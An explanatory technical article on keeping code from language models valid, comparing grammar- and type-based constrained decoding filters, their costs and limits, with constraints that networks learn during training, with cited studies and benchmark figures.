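# Keeping generated code valid: filtering at decoding time or teaching the network the rules

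## Why code generators write invalid programs, and two ways to stop them

A neural code generator is a neural network that writes computer programs, usually from a request in ordinary language. Nearly all of today's generators are large language models, which are networks trained on huge collections of text and code to predict how a piece of writing continues. Their programs are often good, but prediction alone doesn't guarantee that a program follows the rules of its programming language exactly. A compiler, the tool that translates source code into a form a machine can run, rejects programs that break those rules. A generated program may leave a bracket open, use a variable it never declared, or pass a number to a function that accepts only text.

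Programmers can prevent such mistakes in two broad ways. The first is to write a filter, a checker that inspects the program as it is generated and removes every next step that would break a rule. Research papers usually call this method constrained decoding and the checker a constrainer. The second is to choose the network's architecture, loss (the quantity that training reduces) or training data so that the network learns to follow the rule. This is called a learned constraint, and nothing outside the network checks the output.

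### Writing one piece at a time

A language model builds a program from tokens, which are short strings such as `return`, `(` or `num` from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard loop. The network receives the request and the unfinished program, called the prefix, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the prefix. These steps repeat with the longer prefix until the procedure draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

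If x is the request and t₁, t₂, …, tₙ are the tokens, the probability of the whole program is a product of the probabilities at each step:

P(t₁ … tₙ | x) = P(t₁ | x) · P(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · P(tₙ | x, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

The model distribution is the set of probabilities that the network assigns to programs in this way, before any filtering. A setting called the temperature controls how each token is chosen. At temperature 0 the procedure always takes the most probable token, and higher temperatures give unlikely tokens a better chance.

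Some generators write a syntax tree instead of a string. This is the tree of nested constructs that a compiler's parser, which works out a text's structure, would recover from the finished program. The generator usually starts from the root and adds children from top to bottom and left to right, basing each choice on the part of the tree that already exists (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2017, *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness*). A function node might receive a name, a list of parameters and a body, and the body might receive a loop and a return statement. The result always parses because the generator picks only constructs that the grammar permits at each point. Training is harder, though, because trees differ in shape and size, which makes it difficult to process many at once. The tree also settles only the program's structure, so when a leaf needs a variable,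 the generator still has to choose one from probabilities, as a token-by-token generator does.

### From text that parses to a program that works

An example from Mündler and colleagues distinguishes several meanings of "valid". The program is in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that adds types (labels such as "number" or "string" for the kind of value a variable holds). It should report whether a piece of text is a whole number. An earlier line converts the text to a number named `num`, and the unfinished last line ends in `parseInt(num`. Here are five ways to continue it.

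- A semicolon leaves the bracket open, so the program does not parse.
- The letters `ber` turn `num` into `number`, a name that the program never declared.
- An empty pair of brackets, `()`, parses and uses a declared name, but it tries to call `num` as if it were a function, and `num` is a number.
- The text `, 10)` completes the call neatly, but `parseInt` expects a string as its first argument and gets a number.
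- The text `.toString()` converts `num` to a string first, and the program can go on to compile.

CodeLlama 34B, an open model from 2023, generated `, 10)` without constraints. A syntax check alone would have accepted this. Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters and found that only about 6% of compile errors in the generated TypeScript were syntax errors. The type checker, which in TypeScript also catches undeclared names, reported the other 94% or so.

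To compile, a program has to satisfy more than syntax, names and types, and the extra rules differ by language. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, studied 52,669 generated programs in four languages that failed to compile, from seven models, most of them small or no longer recent. They had another language model sort the errors, after checking its judgement against 300 compile errors that two experts had labelled. The commonest kinds, as percentages of all compile errors in each language under a plain prompt, were these:

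| Kind of error | C | C++ | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type mismatch | 21.9 | 20.3 | 43.0 | 43.4 |
| Missing import | 35.5 | 56.6 | 8.1 | 20.5 |
| Undeclared variable | 10.4 | 6.1 | 15.7 | 3.8 |
| Undeclared function | 16.8 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Ownership and lifetime | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

A missing import means that the program uses something from a library without the line that loads the library. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, used the integer type `uint32_t` in C++ without including the header that defines it. C and C++ require such lines for nearly everything, while Java loads its basic package automatically, which explains much of the gap between them. Ownership rules, which exist only in Rust, govern which part of a program may use a piece of memory and for how long. Another type of error is specific to Java, where 16.4% of compile errors came from files without a public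 class.

The table has no row for plain syntax errors because Nogueira and colleagues dropped that class from their scheme. Stray or missing brackets should have been counted among their "other" errors, which stayed below 4% in every language. That is consistent with the TypeScript figure of 6%, although the sorting model often missed errors in the "other" class. The strongest of the seven models, GPT-oss 120B, produced 102 compile errors in C++, compared with 2,486 for Qwen2.5 14B. Only one of the 102 was a missing import, while 30 were type mismatches, the largest named class. So a strong model can avoid almost all careless omissions and still make some type errors.

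A program that compiles may still do the wrong thing. Functional correctness means that the program does what somebody asked for, and researchers usually measure it by running tests. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 115 large tasks, each requiring the model to take a real open-source project from one release to the next. The models worked as agents, editing files and running commands over many steps. Of 3,603 failed subtasks, the code did not compile or link in 28%, and it compiled but behaved wrongly in 39%. In most of the rest, the agent had left out features.

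Code that would not build made up 38% of failures for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 26% for GPT-5.4, and 4% for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the comparison. A perfect filter for every compile-time rule could therefore have rescued at most 116 of the 303 parts that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed and 5 of the 136 that Claude Opus 4.7 failed. The agents could run compilers and tests before submitting their work, so these figures count only the errors that remained, presumably far fewer than in the first drafts.

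Validity rules could not have prevented one of the behavioural failures. A model had to write a function for the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. Its code divided by n − 1 but did not multiply by n, so it returned 0.125 instead of 0.5 in one test. It passed the other six. The correct and incorrect formulas contain the same names and types, so no check of syntax, declarations or types can distinguish them.

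### Why a low error rate is no guarantee

Networks do learn the rules of programming languages from examples. Zhao (2026) argues in *Why Code, Why Now* that code suits machine learning unusually well because every valid program in the training data carries precise information about the language's rules, and most violations have a definite location, such as one line with one mismatched type. But the network learns only a set of probabilities. As Allamanis and colleagues point out, a probabilistic generator of code by definition gives every possible snippet a probability above zero, including those that break the rules, so training can make invalid choices rare but not impossible.

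Rare mistakes add up over a long program. Suppose a program needs 1,000 choices, and each one independently has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule. The program is valid only if all 1,000 are right, and the probability of that is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368,

or about 37%. For a small error rate ε and n choices, the share of valid programs is roughly e^(−εn), so what counts is the product of the error rate and the length. At the same error rate, about 90% of programs with 100 choices are valid, and only about one in 22,000 programs with 10,000 choices. If 99% of the programs with 1,000 choices are to be valid, the error rate has to fall to about one in 100,000.

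The assumption of independence is crude. Many choices carry almost no risk (few models forget the bracket after `if`), and mistakes tend to cluster, since a model that misremembers one library will probably misuse it several times. Clustering puts the same number of mistakes in fewer programs, so a real generator with an average error rate of 0.1% could write valid programs more than 37% of the time. But a single mistake is still enough to break a program, as the calculation assumes. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 wrote one import in the wrong form in a Python project, so the whole package failed to load and all five parts of the task failed. Knock-on failures of this kind made up 15.8% of all failures, compared with 11.1% for direct compile errors.

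Lowering the temperature is an easy precaution that steers sampling away from unlikely tokens. It doesn't guarantee valid code, because even the most probable token can be wrong, and may well be when the program uses an uncommon library.

### Filter the output or train the network

In their survey, revised in 2018, Allamanis and colleagues contrast the two remedies using two models that generate syntax trees. Maddison and Tarlow restrict their generator to variables that the program has already declared. Their software tracks which variables are in scope at each point and discards all others. Amodio and colleagues build a considerably more complex network that is meant to learn such rules, and they do not directly enforce the rules on its output.

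A filter guarantees only that the code obeys the rule it enforces. Allamanis and colleagues write that filtering "always produces correct code", even when the network has not learned to, but "correct" must be read in this limited sense. Earlier in the same survey, they write that no existing model generates code that always "parses, compiles, and executes", and they give Maddison and Tarlow's scope restriction as an example of a constraint that removes some of the inconsistencies. For example, a TypeScript function that sets `name` to the text "Ada" and returns `name * 2` parses and uses no undeclared variable, so it passes a filter for declared variables. The compiler still rejects it because TypeScript does not allow text to be multiplied.

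For the rule it enforces, though, the filter's guarantee is complete and doesn't depend on the quality of the network. Even a network with random weights would use only declared variables behind the same filter, although its programs would be nonsense. The filter only rules out choices that break the rule, so everything else that makes a program useful has to come from the network. A learned constraint doesn't guarantee that any rule will be followed, but it can extend to regularities that nobody has written down.

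Later in the survey, Allamanis and colleagues describe a more general choice between building the structure and constraints of source code into a model explicitly and relying on a general method with enough capacity to find them. General methods are well understood and take little special effort or expertise. Models with built-in structure usually perform better when data are scarce, but somebody has to design and debug them by hand, sometimes afresh for each problem. They add that a problem with a deterministic answer may not need machine learning at all. Whether a variable is in scope has a deterministic answer, which favors filtering in this case. The argument is much weaker for rules that are hard to write down or hard to check in time.

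This trade-off has changed since 2018 because large language models now train on enormous amounts of code in popular languages. It has changed less for uncommon languages and for in-house ones with few examples. The two remedies can also be combined. A filter can only choose among continuations that the network produces, so its results depend on how much probability the network gives to the valid ones.

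### Judging a program before it is finished

A filter has to act while the program is still incomplete. In Mündler and colleagues' version, the sampling procedure draws a token and the filter checks the prefix with that token added. If the check fails, the procedure sets the token's probability to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and draws again. Other filters work out in advance a list of which tokens to allow at a given step, called the mask.

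An ordinary compiler cannot serve as the filter here, because it only checks whether a text is already a valid program. It would reject `parseInt(num`, as it would almost every beginning of every valid program. The filter has to check whether the text is a viable prefix, meaning that some continuation would make it valid. In symbols, with L for the set of valid programs, a prefix s is viable if there is some text s′, possibly empty, such that s followed by s′ belongs to L.

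*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the task is to write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. Suppose a generator has written `1+2`. This prefix is still viable because more digits can turn the 2 into an odd number, as in the correct answer `1+221`. The prefix `1+2+` is dead because the second plus sign completes the number 2, and no continuation can change it.

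Suppose a filter allows a token exactly when it keeps the prefix viable, and allows the end token only when the program is already valid. Every finished program is then valid. The generator also can't get stuck, because it starts from the empty prefix, which is viable, and each allowed token keeps the prefix viable. A viable prefix always has a valid continuation, and the vocabulary contains all the common single characters needed to spell it. The generator can still run out of time or hit a length limit before it finishes.

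Few filters are exact, meaning both sound and complete. A sound filter lets through only valid programs, and a complete one lets through every valid program. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of filters with only one of these properties. If the goal is valid Java 25 programs, a filter that accepts only valid Java 8 programs is sound, because Java 25 still accepts them, but incomplete, because it blocks every program that uses a newer feature. In a typed language, a filter that checks only syntax is complete, because every valid program has correct syntax, but unsound, because it lets through programs with type errors.

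Nagy and colleagues apply "sound" and "complete" to prefixes instead of finished programs. In their usage, a sound checker accepts only viable prefixes, and a complete checker accepts every viable prefix. If a checker sometimes accepts a dead prefix, the output can still be sound in the previous paragraph's sense, provided that something checks the finished program before releasing it. But the generator loses time backing out of dead ends.

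How close a filter can come to being both sound and complete depends on the rule. Nagy and colleagues note that viability is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine whether each prefix is viable and always finish. This is so even for rules that a computer can easily check on a finished program, because a prefix can be continued into infinitely many programs. Viability is decidable for some common rules but not for others.

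**Brackets** are the easy case, along with everything else that a context-free grammar can express. Such a grammar is a set of rewriting rules that apply regardless of the surrounding code. For example, a rule may allow a statement to consist of `if`, an expression in brackets and another statement. A filter for brackets keeps a list of open brackets and admits a closing bracket only if it matches the most recent one on the list. For context-free syntax in general, sound and complete checkers exist.

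**Declaration before use** is a rule that a context-free grammar cannot express, because whether `num` may appear depends on what was declared earlier in the program. It is still easy to check on a prefix, since the earlier declarations are already in the text. The filter keeps a list of the names in scope and admits only those names. It also accepts a partial name such as `nu` if a name on the list begins with those letters. Mündler and colleagues handle the requirement that a function return a value in much the same way. If some path through the function does not yet return one, their filter prevents the function from ending and forces another statement.

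**Types** require the filter to look ahead. If a program needs a number and the generator has written `1 + myString`, a type checker for finished programs would correctly reject it. But the generator may write `.length` next, which would make the expression a number. So the filter must search for a chain of operations that could follow and lead to the right type. Since types can nest without limit, the search might never end. Mündler and colleagues limit the search, which keeps their filter sound but makes it reject some valid programs. Nagy and colleagues note that no checker can be both sound and complete for their typed subset of TypeScript, so they chose one that accepts every viable prefix but also some that can't lead to a valid program.

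**Forward references** are uses of a function, variable or class that the program defines only later. Biagiola and colleagues show a solution by the small model Gemma 2 2B that counts palindromes by calling a function `isPalindrome` defined further down. TypeScript accepts this, but the filter of Mündler and colleagues does not. It accepts the letters `is`, because the built-in function `isNaN` begins with them, and stops the generator there. Biagiola and colleagues argue that no filter can enforce such references token by token without going back over earlier choices, since the text that justifies the call may be hundreds of tokens away. A filter could perhaps accept the call provisionally and prevent the program from ending until the definition appeared. But it would be simpler to leave the feature out, because the filter would have to record what each call assumed about the function's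 parameters and result, and check the later definition against those assumptions.

**Behaviour on all inputs** cannot be checked in general, even for a finished program, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, let alone whether it always returns the right answer. Narrow versions of the problem can be solved. Nagy and colleagues can force a generator to write only programs equivalent to a given reference program, provided a fixed set of rewriting rules is enough to establish the equivalence. Other cases rely on tests. Zhao ranks testing below compilation as a source of feedback because tests can prove a program wrong but never right. A test also needs a program that runs, so it usually comes too late to guide the choice of the next token.

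## Building a filter for syntax

A filter for syntax starts with a context-free grammar. For a small language of sums such as `(3+4)+12`, these rules are enough:

- An expression is a term, or an expression followed by `+` and a term.
- A term is a number, or an expression in round brackets.
- A number is one or more digits.

Real languages need far more rules. The Go, Java and Python grammars in Park, Zhou and D'Antoni's *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) have between 353 and 520 rules each, even though they are simplified. Gaps are easy to miss. The Java grammar, which came from an earlier tool called SynCode, has no generic types, so it forbids `List<String>`. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Yongmin Li, Yihong Dong and colleagues (2026) found that SynCode's SQL grammar could not parse `NOT` in a condition. One way to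 catch such gaps is to run the filter over existing programs and look for tokens it forbids. A later section covers the damage that uncaught gaps do.

### The masking procedure

As the model writes, a parser reads the output and keeps a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at one end. The stack works like the list of open brackets described earlier, except that each item also records what still has to come. After the prefix `(3+4`, the stack records one open bracket, and the parser is in the middle of a number. Each generation step then runs as follows.

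1. The network computes a probability p(t) for every token t in the vocabulary.
2. The filter works out the mask from the parser's state: m(t) is 1 if the token keeps the prefix viable and 0 if it does not.
3. The sampling procedure sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to one:

   p′(t) = p(t)·m(t) / Σᵤ p(u)·m(u), where u runs over the whole vocabulary.

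4. It draws a token from p′ and appends it to the prefix.
5. The parser reads the new token and updates its stack, so it never has to start again from the beginning.

Suppose the vocabulary has only seven tokens that matter, and the network gives them these probabilities after `(3+4`:

| Token | p | m | p′ | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `)` | 0.30 | 1 | 0.566 | closes the open bracket |
| `))` | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | only one bracket is open |
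| end | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | the bracket is still open |
| `)+` | 0.10 | 1 | 0.189 | closes the bracket and continues the sum |
| `+` | 0.08 | 1 | 0.151 | continues the sum inside the bracket |
| `5` | 0.05 | 1 | 0.094 | turns 4 into 45 |
| `(` | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | a bracket cannot follow a number |

The four allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.53, so the procedure divides each token's probability by 0.53. If it then draws `)`, the prefix becomes `(3+4)`. The filter now allows `+` and the end token but forbids another digit or closing bracket.

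In practice, the softmax function does the rescaling. The network produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which is to set the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. Those tokens then get probability zero, and the others keep their proportions. In the example, `)` is three times as likely as `)+` both before and after filtering, although the proportions between whole programs can change, as a later section explains.

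The filter of Mündler and colleagues draws a token and then checks it, and gives the same probabilities as a full mask. It checks only the tokens it draws, which saves time if each check is slow and the model's tokens are usually valid. Syntax checks can be fast enough that most engines, the programs that compute masks, check the whole vocabulary at every step.

The filter guarantees that output will parse only if generation stops with the end token. If generation reaches a token or time limit first, the output can break off anywhere, for example at `(3+4`, so software that uses it should check why generation stopped.

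The guarantee also assumes that the engine computes its masks correctly. To test this, Yongmin Li and colleagues fed several engines 1,000 real programs in each of Java, Go and SQL. Most engines accepted more than 99% of the programs. But Formatron accepted only about 67% of the SQL files because it rejected column aliases, and LLGuidance stopped with an error that the Go grammar was too complex.

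### When tokens and grammar symbols do not line up

Most parsers for programming languages work on symbols, such as numbers, names and operators, after a lexer groups the characters into them. A language model's tokens are pieces of text common in its training data, and their boundaries often don't match those of the symbols.

A single token can span several symbols, as `)+` does in the table above. Many models also have a token `):`, which contains a closing bracket and a colon. In Python, both symbols fit after `def area(r`, but only the bracket fits after `print(r`, so there the filter has to forbid the whole token. A token can also contain only part of a symbol. The word `return` may be split into `ret` and `urn`, and after `4` the lexer cannot determine whether the number is complete until it reads the next character.

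GreatGramma, a tool by Park and colleagues, handles the mismatch with a table built before generation. For each lexer state and token, the table lists the sequences of symbols that could result. If the lexer is in the middle of a number, the token `)+` produces a number, a closing bracket and a plus sign, while `5` continues the number. During generation, the filter uses the parser to find which sequences are acceptable, then looks up the tokens that produce them. Many tokens lead to the same sequence (`5`, `17` and `402` all continue a number), so the parser has far fewer cases to check than there are tokens.

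The table assumes that the lexer always takes the longest symbol it can, as most lexers do. Such a lexer reads `++` as one increment operator instead of two plus signs. This fails in Java when one generic type contains another, as in `List<List<T>>`. The lexer reads the final `>>` as the right-shift operator, but the parser needs two closing brackets. Park and colleagues suggest having the lexer produce both readings in such cases and letting the parser choose, but their tool does not yet do this.

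Dong and colleagues' XGrammar engine has no separate lexer. Its parser reads bytes, so it can stop at any point within a symbol. Reading bytes also helps with tokens that contain only part of a character, which occur with accented letters and non-Latin scripts. GreatGramma's lexer assumes that each character fits in one token. Yongmin Li and colleagues reused that lexer in a system that wrongly rejected a few programs, and they traced some of these errors to this assumption.

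### Writing the syntax tree instead of the text

A generator that writes grammar symbols directly avoids this mismatch. This was the leading approach before large pretrained models. The best-known example is the network in *A Syntactic Neural Model for General-Purpose Code Generation* (Yin and Neubig, 2017), which builds a Python syntax tree with two kinds of action. ApplyRule expands a node of the tree with a grammar rule, and GenToken fills a leaf with a name or value. To write `sorted(my_list, reverse=True)`, the network applies the rule for a function call, which creates places for the function, its arguments and its keyword arguments. It then fills the first place with `sorted` and copies `my_list` from the request. At each node, the network can choose only among the rules for that type of node, so the finished tree is always grammatical. A standard tool then turns the tree into text.

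The experiments used 533 training examples of cards from the game Hearthstone, written as Python classes, and 16,000 lines from the web framework Django, which is little data by today's standards. The network reproduced the reference program exactly in 16.2% of the Hearthstone tests and 71.6% of the Django tests, compared with 4.5% and 62.3% for the best earlier code generation system, which wrote plain text. Yin and Neubig also tested a system that generated trees without a built-in grammar and had to learn the rules from the examples. It produced ungrammatical trees in 21.2% of the Hearthstone tests and 10.9% of the Django tests.

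So with a few hundred or a few thousand examples, networks of that period did not learn even syntax reliably. But validity alone does not explain the gain. Yin and Neubig also took a translation model that writes programs as plain text and picked the best grammatical program among its top five candidates, and its results hardly improved. Their own model's accuracy on Django fell from 71.6% to 32.3% when it could not copy words from the request. Of 100 Django failures they examined, 30 came from copying a variable name wrongly, which no grammar could have prevented.

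Work on tree generators continued for some years. *TreeGen* (2019) predicts grammar rules with a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Pretraining then changed what was practical. In 2021 Shaw and colleagues further trained T5-3B, a general text model, on Spider, a benchmark for translating questions into SQL database queries. The resulting system wrote SQL as ordinary text, and *Improving Generalization in Semantic Parsing by Increasing Natural Language Variation* (2024) describes it as competitive.

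In the same year, *PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) added a filter to such models. PICARD works with beam search, which extends several candidate programs in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. To save time, it checks only the few most probable next tokens of each candidate, as *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022) explains. PICARD removes candidates that break the grammar, such as one with an empty `count()`, or that name a table the database does not have. Scholak and colleagues report that it turned T5 models with passable results into the best systems of the time on two SQL benchmarks.

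PICARD is a separate module that works with any model that generates text left to right, as *Semantic Parsing for Complex Data Retrieval* (2023) points out. Four of the top ten systems on Spider's leaderboard were using it by then. That flexibility is probably the main reason filters replaced tree generators. A pretrained model has learned to predict pieces of text, and much of what it has learned about programming is tied to them. Making it predict grammar rules would mean replacing its output layer and retraining it for each new language. A filter leaves the network unchanged and needs only a new grammar for each language.

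### What a filter costs

The simplest way to compute a full mask is to test every token in the vocabulary with the parser, but Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 about 262,000. Dong and colleagues built such a filter as a baseline for JSON, a common format for structured data, and it took 65.8 milliseconds per mask. In their tests, Llama 3.1 8B took about 6.2 milliseconds to produce a token, so the filter would have made generation roughly ten times slower.

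XGrammar moves most of this work to a preprocessing stage. Whether a token fits usually depends only on the parser's position within the current rule, which is recorded at the top of the stack. Inside a JSON string, for example, almost any text is valid regardless of what surrounds the string. XGrammar checks such tokens in advance for every position. Tokens that run past the end of the current rule, like `))` in the earlier example, have to be checked during generation because they depend on what lies deeper in the stack. For JSON and Llama 3.1, only 1,134 tokens remained, and XGrammar cut these to 120 by also working out in advance what text could follow each rule. The time per mask fell to 0.018 milliseconds.

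XGrammar also computes the rest of the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the network, so the filter adds little time. The two can run at once because both need only the earlier tokens. With the filter on, Llama 3.1 8B took 6.3 milliseconds per token instead of 6.2 when serving one request, and 9.2 instead of 9.0 when serving 16 at once.

JSON has a small grammar, though, and programming languages are much harder. Yongmin Li and colleagues measured the average time per mask in August 2026, on a single processor thread. These are their figures in milliseconds for the Llama 3 vocabulary:

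| Engine | Java | Go | SQL | JSON schemas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 310 | 282 | 325 | 26 |
| GreatGramma | 21 | 27 | 21 | 8.6 |
| LLGuidance | 1.4 | failed | 0.83 | 0.073 |
| Parser Stack Classification | 0.0024 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0023 |

(A JSON schema is a description of the fields that a particular piece of JSON must contain, so each schema needs its own grammar.)

These times for XGrammar are far higher than those Dong and colleagues published, which were below 0.04 milliseconds for JSON and below 0.2 for a version of Python. Their Python grammar covered only basic control flow and four data types and ignored indentation, which explains part of the gap. XGrammar had also switched to a different parsing algorithm by 2026. Neither fact obviously explains the slow JSON result, and converting the grammars between the engines' formats may have contributed. In both papers the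 team's own engine was fastest, so anyone choosing an engine should time it on the grammar they intend to use.

GreatGramma, the flexible method of February 2025, mainly sped up preprocessing. For the Llama 3 vocabulary, it prepared the Go, Java and Python grammars in 106 to 171 seconds, while SynCode needed 37 to 46 minutes. Outlines prepared them in under five seconds but then took about 13 seconds per token. Park and colleagues report that XGrammar, at the time, failed to compile the Java grammar and hung or crashed on the other two.

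Parser Stack Classification (PSC) does the analysis in advance even for tokens that XGrammar has to check during generation. For example, `))` fits exactly when the stack shows two open brackets that can close one after the other, and a simple machine can recognise this pattern by reading down the stack. Yongmin Li and colleagues prove that such a machine, a finite automaton, exists for every token if the grammar is deterministic, meaning that the parser never has to follow two readings at once. PSC merges the machines for all tokens into one. During generation, it reads the stack once and gets a precomputed mask, so the time does not depend on the size of the vocabulary. On programming languages, PSC was 300 to 700 times faster than LLGuidance, the next best engine, and on JSON schemas it was about 30 times faster.

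The filter requires heavy preprocessing. For the Llama 3 vocabulary, this took 8 minutes and 41 gibibytes of memory for Java, 20 minutes and 88 gibibytes for Go, and 78 minutes and 255 gibibytes for SQL. An average JSON schema took 28 seconds and 3 gibibytes. Each pair of grammar and vocabulary needs preprocessing only once, and the results take up at most 59 mebibytes on disk, so a model's developer could run it and publish the results.

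Users who have to do it themselves need to know when it pays off. Let P be the preprocessing time, and suppose that another engine takes r times as long as PSC to generate the same text. PSC breaks even after T seconds of generation, where P + T = rT, so

T = P / (r − 1).

For Java and the small model Llama 3.2 1B, Yongmin Li and colleagues put the break-even point against LLGuidance at 147 seconds of generation. With P = 467 seconds, this implies that r is about 4.2. The break-even point is 47 minutes for SQL and 25 seconds for a JSON schema. Larger models spend more time running the network, which brings r closer to 1 and delays the break-even point. If LLGuidance were only 10% slower overall, the break-even point for Java would be 78 minutes.

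The size of r also depends on how many requests a server handles together. A server handling 128 requests needs 128 masks at each step. At 1.4 milliseconds per mask, a single processor thread would take over 170 milliseconds to compute them, far longer than a small model needs for the step. PSC would take 0.3 milliseconds. In tests with the serving program vLLM, PSC came close to the speed of unfiltered generation. Its lead over LLGuidance grew with the number of requests and shrank with the size of the model.

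Yongmin Li and colleagues recommend that users preprocess new JSON schemas themselves, but this makes sense only for schemas they will use many times. An AI agent that can call outside tools may face a different set of tools, and so a different grammar, at every request, and few users would wait 28 seconds for the first word. Linzhang Li, Yixin Dong and colleagues (2026) built *XGrammar-2* for this situation. It computes the stored masks for a parser position only when generation first reaches it, and it reuses parts that different grammars share. When they drew 500 tools at random for each request from a pool of 1,908, no two requests had the same grammar, but 95.6% of the parts were reusable. XGrammar-2 needed about 10 milliseconds to prepare a grammar, while the original XGrammar needed over 1,000. Generation took at most 6% longer than without a filter. The team has built it into vLLM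 and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, so developers who use either can filter syntax without writing their own engine.

For code, a syntax filter brings only a modest benefit, even when it adds almost no overhead. Yongmin Li and colleagues had three very small models write Go programs for 939 tasks. The filter raised the share of tasks that Llama 3.2 1B solved from 13.1% to 13.2% on the first attempt, and from 27.8% to 29.9% with 50 attempts per task. Such small gains are unsurprising because syntax errors cause only a small share of compilation failures in generated code. Filtering helps much more with unfamiliar formats. Gemma 3 270M, a tiny model, produced the right JSON in 28.3% of cases without a filter, 29.3% with a filter for JSON in general, and 56.6% with a filter for the specific schema.

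### Models that do not write from left to right

Everything so far assumes that the text before the model's current position is complete. Diffusion language models instead start with a fixed number of blanks, predict probabilities for all of them at once, fill in a few, and repeat until none remain. Writing several tokens per step can be faster, but it leaves gaps in the middle of an unfinished program, and an ordinary parser cannot read past them.

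Each blank holds exactly one token, so a filter can mistakenly accept a token that leaves too little room for the missing code. Suppose a model writing C++ has produced `for (`, followed by one blank, and now proposes `)` for the position after the blank. The header of an ordinary C++ loop needs two semicolons, and most vocabularies have no single token that supplies everything missing. An earlier filter by Mündler and co-authors, separate from their type filter, treats a gap as if it could hold any number of tokens, so it accepts the bracket and the program can no longer become valid. Other filters for diffusion models, such as the one in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), use finite automata, which suit simple patterns but cannot match brackets nested to any depth.

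*Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces LAVE, a method that fills the gaps with the model's own predictions. When the model proposes a token, LAVE fills the blanks to the left of that token by sampling from the probabilities the model has already computed. It does this ten times, and an ordinary parser checks each of the ten gapless prefixes. If at least one can be extended to a valid program, LAVE accepts the proposed token. Otherwise the model has to propose another. After five failures in a row, LAVE replaces the text so far with the last gapless prefix that passed the check. If that changes nothing, it adds one token using an ordinary mask, and generation continues from there.

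An accepted token is therefore always safe, but LAVE may reject a good one if all ten guesses happen to fail. To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues took the beginnings of correct C++ programs and blanked out about a fifth of the tokens. Ten guesses were enough to find a viable filling in 98.1% of cases for the model Dream 7B and 97.3% for LLaDA 8B. Real generation can be harder than this test, because LAVE picks the token for each blank separately, and the tokens are more likely to clash when there are more blanks.

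LAVE still raised the share of C++ programs that parsed from 74–80% to 91–97% across four open diffusion models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For JSON, the share rose from 85–90% to at least 99%. Forcing a diffusion model to write from left to right makes an ordinary filter usable, but with LLaDA 8B it lowered the share of C++ programs that parsed from 74.2% to 66.3%, because the model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space.

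Zhang and colleagues call the extra running time negligible. That is fair for JSON, Java and Go, where it averaged between 2% and 7%, but their figures for C++ average about 28%, and one model took 65% longer.

LAVE did not reach 100% validity in most tests, even though it accepts only tokens that leave a valid program possible. Zhang and colleagues examined every invalid output and found that each had reached the maximum length of 256 tokens. The models kept repeating themselves, for example by adding one blank line after another. The grammar allows any number of blank lines, so the filter did not stop them, and the programs were still incomplete at the limit.

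## Extending the filter to variable names and types

To block undeclared variables, a filter has to keep a record of the declarations so far. *Structured Generative Models of Natural Source Code* (Maddison and Tarlow, 2014) describes a generator of C# programs that keeps such a record.

### Keeping track of the variables in scope

Their generator takes no request. It learned what C# code looks like from a collection of 2,261 solutions to programming contests, and it writes programs as syntax trees. Meanwhile, ordinary software keeps a list of the variables in scope. Each entry holds the variable's name, its type, and how recently the program declared it and last gave it a value. Fixed rules update the list. Method parameters go on it, as do local variables after their declaration and class fields that the class has already defined, and variables come off when their scope ends. (An attribute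 grammar carries the same kind of information, and a later section describes its use in training.)

When the generator comes to a place for a name, it first chooses between two options, "local" and "global". If it chooses local, it picks a variable v from the list S with probability

P(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σᵤ exp(s(u)), where u runs over the variables in S

and s(v) is a learned score for how well v's entry fits the surrounding code. The sum covers only variables in scope, so an undeclared name has probability zero, just as it would behind a mask.

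The global option can produce any identifier, declared or not. Maddison and Tarlow needed it because their list leaves out methods, library names and fields that the class defines later. Their generator can therefore still write an undeclared name, and the guarantee holds only for names it draws from the list. About 61% of names in their test programs fell under the local option.

Maddison and Tarlow measured how well the model predicted programs by people whose code it had not seen, not how many generated programs were valid. Their measure was the average base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. The scope list raised this average from −3.28 to −2.33, so the probability of a typical token rose from 2^(−3.28) ≈ 0.10 to 2^(−2.33) ≈ 0.20. The whole gain came from predicting tokens. Predicting the shape of the tree became very slightly harder, since the model now also had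 to choose between local and global. On average, a global name still took more than four times as many bits to predict as a local one.

Adding types was less successful. When Maddison and Tarlow had the model label every expression with its type, its predictions got worse overall because the labels were themselves hard to predict. They therefore used a variable's type only as one more feature in the score. One loop sampled from the resulting model declares an integer `i` and then runs `i = i.Replace("X", i)`. The variable is in scope, but the line cannot compile because `Replace` is an operation on text.

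### An automaton that accepts only viable prefixes

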